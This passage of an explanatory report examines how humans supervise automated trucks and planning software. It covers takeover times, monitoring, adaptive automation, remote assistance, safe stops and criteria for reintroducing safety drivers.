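| Time to take over | Distance covered | Distance covered, then braking to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 140 m | 270 m |
| 8 seconds | 220 m | 350 m |
| 10 seconds | 280 m | 410 m |
| 17 seconds | 470 m | 600 m |

The times in the table other than ten seconds come from two American studies that Waymo cites. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a 2015 NHTSA study, some participants took up to 17 seconds. Waymo chose these figures to defend its own decision, and the slowest participants' times reveal little about the typical driver, but a system has to work for slow drivers too.

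Suppose one driver in 50 needs more than ten seconds to take over, and each truck requests a takeover every 500 miles. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 4,000 miles a week, would make 1,600 requests a week, and in about 32 cases the driver would not take over in time. The trucks must therefore be able to stop safely by themselves, and once they can, there is much less reason to pay someone to be ready to take over.

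Takeovers work much better when the need for them is predictable. If the truck's approved route ends in ten miles, it can give the driver several minutes to wake up, look around and take the wheel. A human backup is therefore better suited to the edge of an operational design domain than to a sudden hazard inside it.

### What simulators leave out

Much of the research on takeovers takes place in driving simulators. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed simulator and road studies of cars that steer and control their speed. Drivers rated their workload at 23 out of 100 in these cars and 44 when driving by hand. In the automated cars, they also completed about two and a half times as many tasks on an in-car screen as they did when driving by hand.

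When researchers gave drivers of automated vehicles instructions or a reason to look for objects, the drivers noticed more than people driving by hand, because they had attention to spare. Drivers who were busy with something else noticed less. A study that tells participants to watch the road may therefore overestimate how attentive a company's backup drivers will be in daily work.

Simulator participants also know that something is likely to happen within the hour, and that nobody will die if they respond badly. They have rarely supervised the same road for six months or reached the tenth hour of a shift. Most drive simulated cars, so the studies are weak evidence of how quickly someone can steady a loaded tractor-trailer in a crosswind. Many studies measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or brake, which may be before the driver understands what is wrong. Simulator times are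 therefore more useful for comparing two kinds of warning than for predicting how long a tired truck driver will need.

### Watching the driver

A camera in the cab can track the driver's eyes and sound an alarm when the driver looks away from the road. This is cheap, and Tesla has relied mainly on it since 2024. But Tesla warns in its manual that the monitoring does not work in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes, according to Digital Trends. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

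A freight company can prevent much of the inattention among its backup drivers because it owns the cab and can review the recordings, which Uber rarely did before the crash in Tempe. It can also give drivers small tasks. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) describes asking test drivers to press a button on the steering wheel during long quiet stretches to check their reactions.

Both methods can catch a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone, but not one who is watching the road and thinking about something else. NHTSA's doubts about Tesla's 2023 remedy, which included more prominent alerts and extra checks on whether drivers were engaged, are a reason not to expect too much from alarms. Constant filming is also unpleasant to work under and may make safety drivers harder to hire.

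### Taking turns

Adaptive automation, which moves a task back and forth between the person and the machine, is another way to keep people involved. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared it with a fixed division of work or with manual work. Measures related to safety, such as noticing critical events, were about 0.30 standard deviations better with adaptive automation, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.55. At the central estimate, the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it.

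The gain is modest, and part of it may come from comparing some automation with none, because the studies used different baselines. Benefits were largest when the system responded to the person's state, such as signs of overload, and smallest when it stepped in after poor performance. Badly timed switches can leave people unsure who is in control. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

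Taking turns with the AI has few drawbacks in planning, where the company can give the planner a random tenth of the orders to work out unaided. Taking turns has more drawbacks in a truck, because an hour of manual driving uses up some of the driver's legal hours and exposes other road users to ordinary human error. An operator would have to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of an alert driver for the rest of the shift.

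### Showing the machine's evidence

People may recover faster from a machine's mistake if they can see the information it used. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes tests of this idea with 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of only sound suggestions, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another.

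Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights from the side. They did slightly better while the software worked and much better when it first failed, and they knew more about the state of the airspace. But each person can experience only one first failure, so the main result rests on a single response from each of about 24 people per group. The display showed raw traffic data, so the result may not carry over to written explanations of the software's reasoning. The accountants who lost track of fixed assets had software that could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations.

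In the bottled-water warehouse, the screen could show last week's sales and any known events next to the proposed order of 420 cases. It could also show how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast is 60 cases a day, the planner can move on when the likely range is 50 to 70, but has reason to stop and think when it is 20 to 100. Reading all this takes time, though, and if every order comes with a page of charts, the planner will soon stop reading them.

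### Limits on remote staff

A regulator could cap the number of vehicles per remote assistant. A cap is easy to check but can be wasteful. At one assistant for every ten trucks, a fleet of 200 would need 20 assistants, even if five were enough on an ordinary day. A limit on waiting time would more directly address how quickly help comes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds and set licensing and training standards for remote staff.

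Neither kind of limit guarantees a correct answer. In January 2026, a Waymo that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a remote agent made a mistake, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was short of time or asleep. An operator can reduce such errors by having a second person confirm the few answers where a mistake could kill someone, though this makes the stop longer.

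Limits set for ordinary days fail when many vehicles need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stalled at dead traffic lights, and staff had to collect at least 63 by hand. One emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

### Stopping without help

A vehicle that can stop safely by itself is the most complete alternative because it needs no alert person. The California DMV's draft rules, *Express Terms* (2026), define the goal as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip should not continue. Engineers call this the minimal risk condition.

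A stop in the wrong place can be deadly. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that two fatal American crashes involved Teslas standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. To avoid stopping in traffic, a truck needs enough working brakes, steering and power to reach the shoulder, and a route that has shoulders. Both requirements cost money, and the second rules out roads without shoulders.

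A safe stop also depends on the software detecting a problem. The Waymos at the construction site did not pull over, because their software had not detected that they were in the wrong place. Safe stops therefore work much better for broken sensors than for mistakes the software does not detect, and a company has to look for those mistakes while trained people are still aboard.

### Why an observer is not a backup

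California's draft rules define a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the system and can take over immediately, and a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. An observer is much closer to a passenger, even when sitting in the driver's seat.

If the truck makes a mistake without recognising it, the observer gets no warning and has no duty to be watching. Even an observer who happened to notice would need something like the five to eight seconds measured in the Virginia study to take over, and the truck would travel another 140 to 220 metres in that time. An observer may also lack the practice that a safety driver gets, and in a Level 4 truck need not be within the legal limits on driving hours.

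A company that quietly hopes its observers will step in also makes its own safety evidence less reliable. If an observer takes the wheel and prevents a crash, the company may record the trip as driverless and free of incidents. It should report every intervention and leave the observer out of its safety case. It can justify the observer's wage by the work they do once the truck has stopped, such as checking a tyre or driving the truck out of a storm.

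### When to move forward or back

A company can decide in advance when to widen a handover and when to put people back. The table lists criteria for both.

| Criterion | Reason to move forward | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Few are needed, and reviewers find that staff missed little | Staff let planted errors through |
| Near misses | The rate stays at or below the agreed level | The rate jumps, or the same mistake returns after a repair |
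| Conditions | The next road or product resembles the last | Roadworks, weather or demand differ from those tested |
| Trained staff | Enough people can still do the work by hand | Too few remain to cover a failure |

Near misses are especially useful because they come before the harm. California barred Waymo from freeways even though there was no freeway injury to cite. But a company needs to set a numerical limit, or it will explain each near miss away. Suppose a fleet usually has two near misses per 100,000 miles, and the company agrees to bring back safety drivers if it records five or more over that distance. If that rate stayed the same, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 5% of 100,000-mile stretches. If the true rate doubled, the rule would catch the change only 37% of the time in the first stretch, and 75% of the time within three stretches. A lower limit would catch more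 real increases but cause more false alarms.

California has published the most detailed steps toward driverless trucks. Before applying to deploy heavy autonomous trucks, a manufacturer must test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and 500,000 without one, with at least 200,000 of the total in California. It must also submit a safety case. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that any of seven listed changes, such as new days of operation, requires a modified permit and more miles. As with Aurora's record, half a million miles may be enough to reveal an unsafe system, but a clean record over that distance doesn't prove that a system is safe.

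The state's criteria for reversing the handover are looser. The DMV can limit a company's fleet, speed, roads or weather, or suspend its permit for an "imminent hazard", which the draft defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the agency investigates. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV has not announced a pass mark.

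Operators have published less. Aurora has described closing its safety case before removing drivers, but it apparently hasn't said what would make it put them back. In 2016 Musk wrote that Tesla would stop calling Autopilot "beta" once it was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle, but that was a condition for changing a label, and drivers would still have had to supervise. Companies that test in California must report each year how often safety drivers took over, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Outsiders could use these counts to set criteria, though the counts leave out mistakes that the drivers missed.

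The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect, because when a planner retires, nothing goes wrong at the time. If a warehouse orders 1,000 products a day and each takes three minutes by hand, ordering without the software takes 50 hours of work a day, or about seven planners. Once only four planners can still order by hand, the company can't simply switch back. It should either train three more or agree on a cruder fallback, such as repeating last week's orders, before it automates the next group of products.
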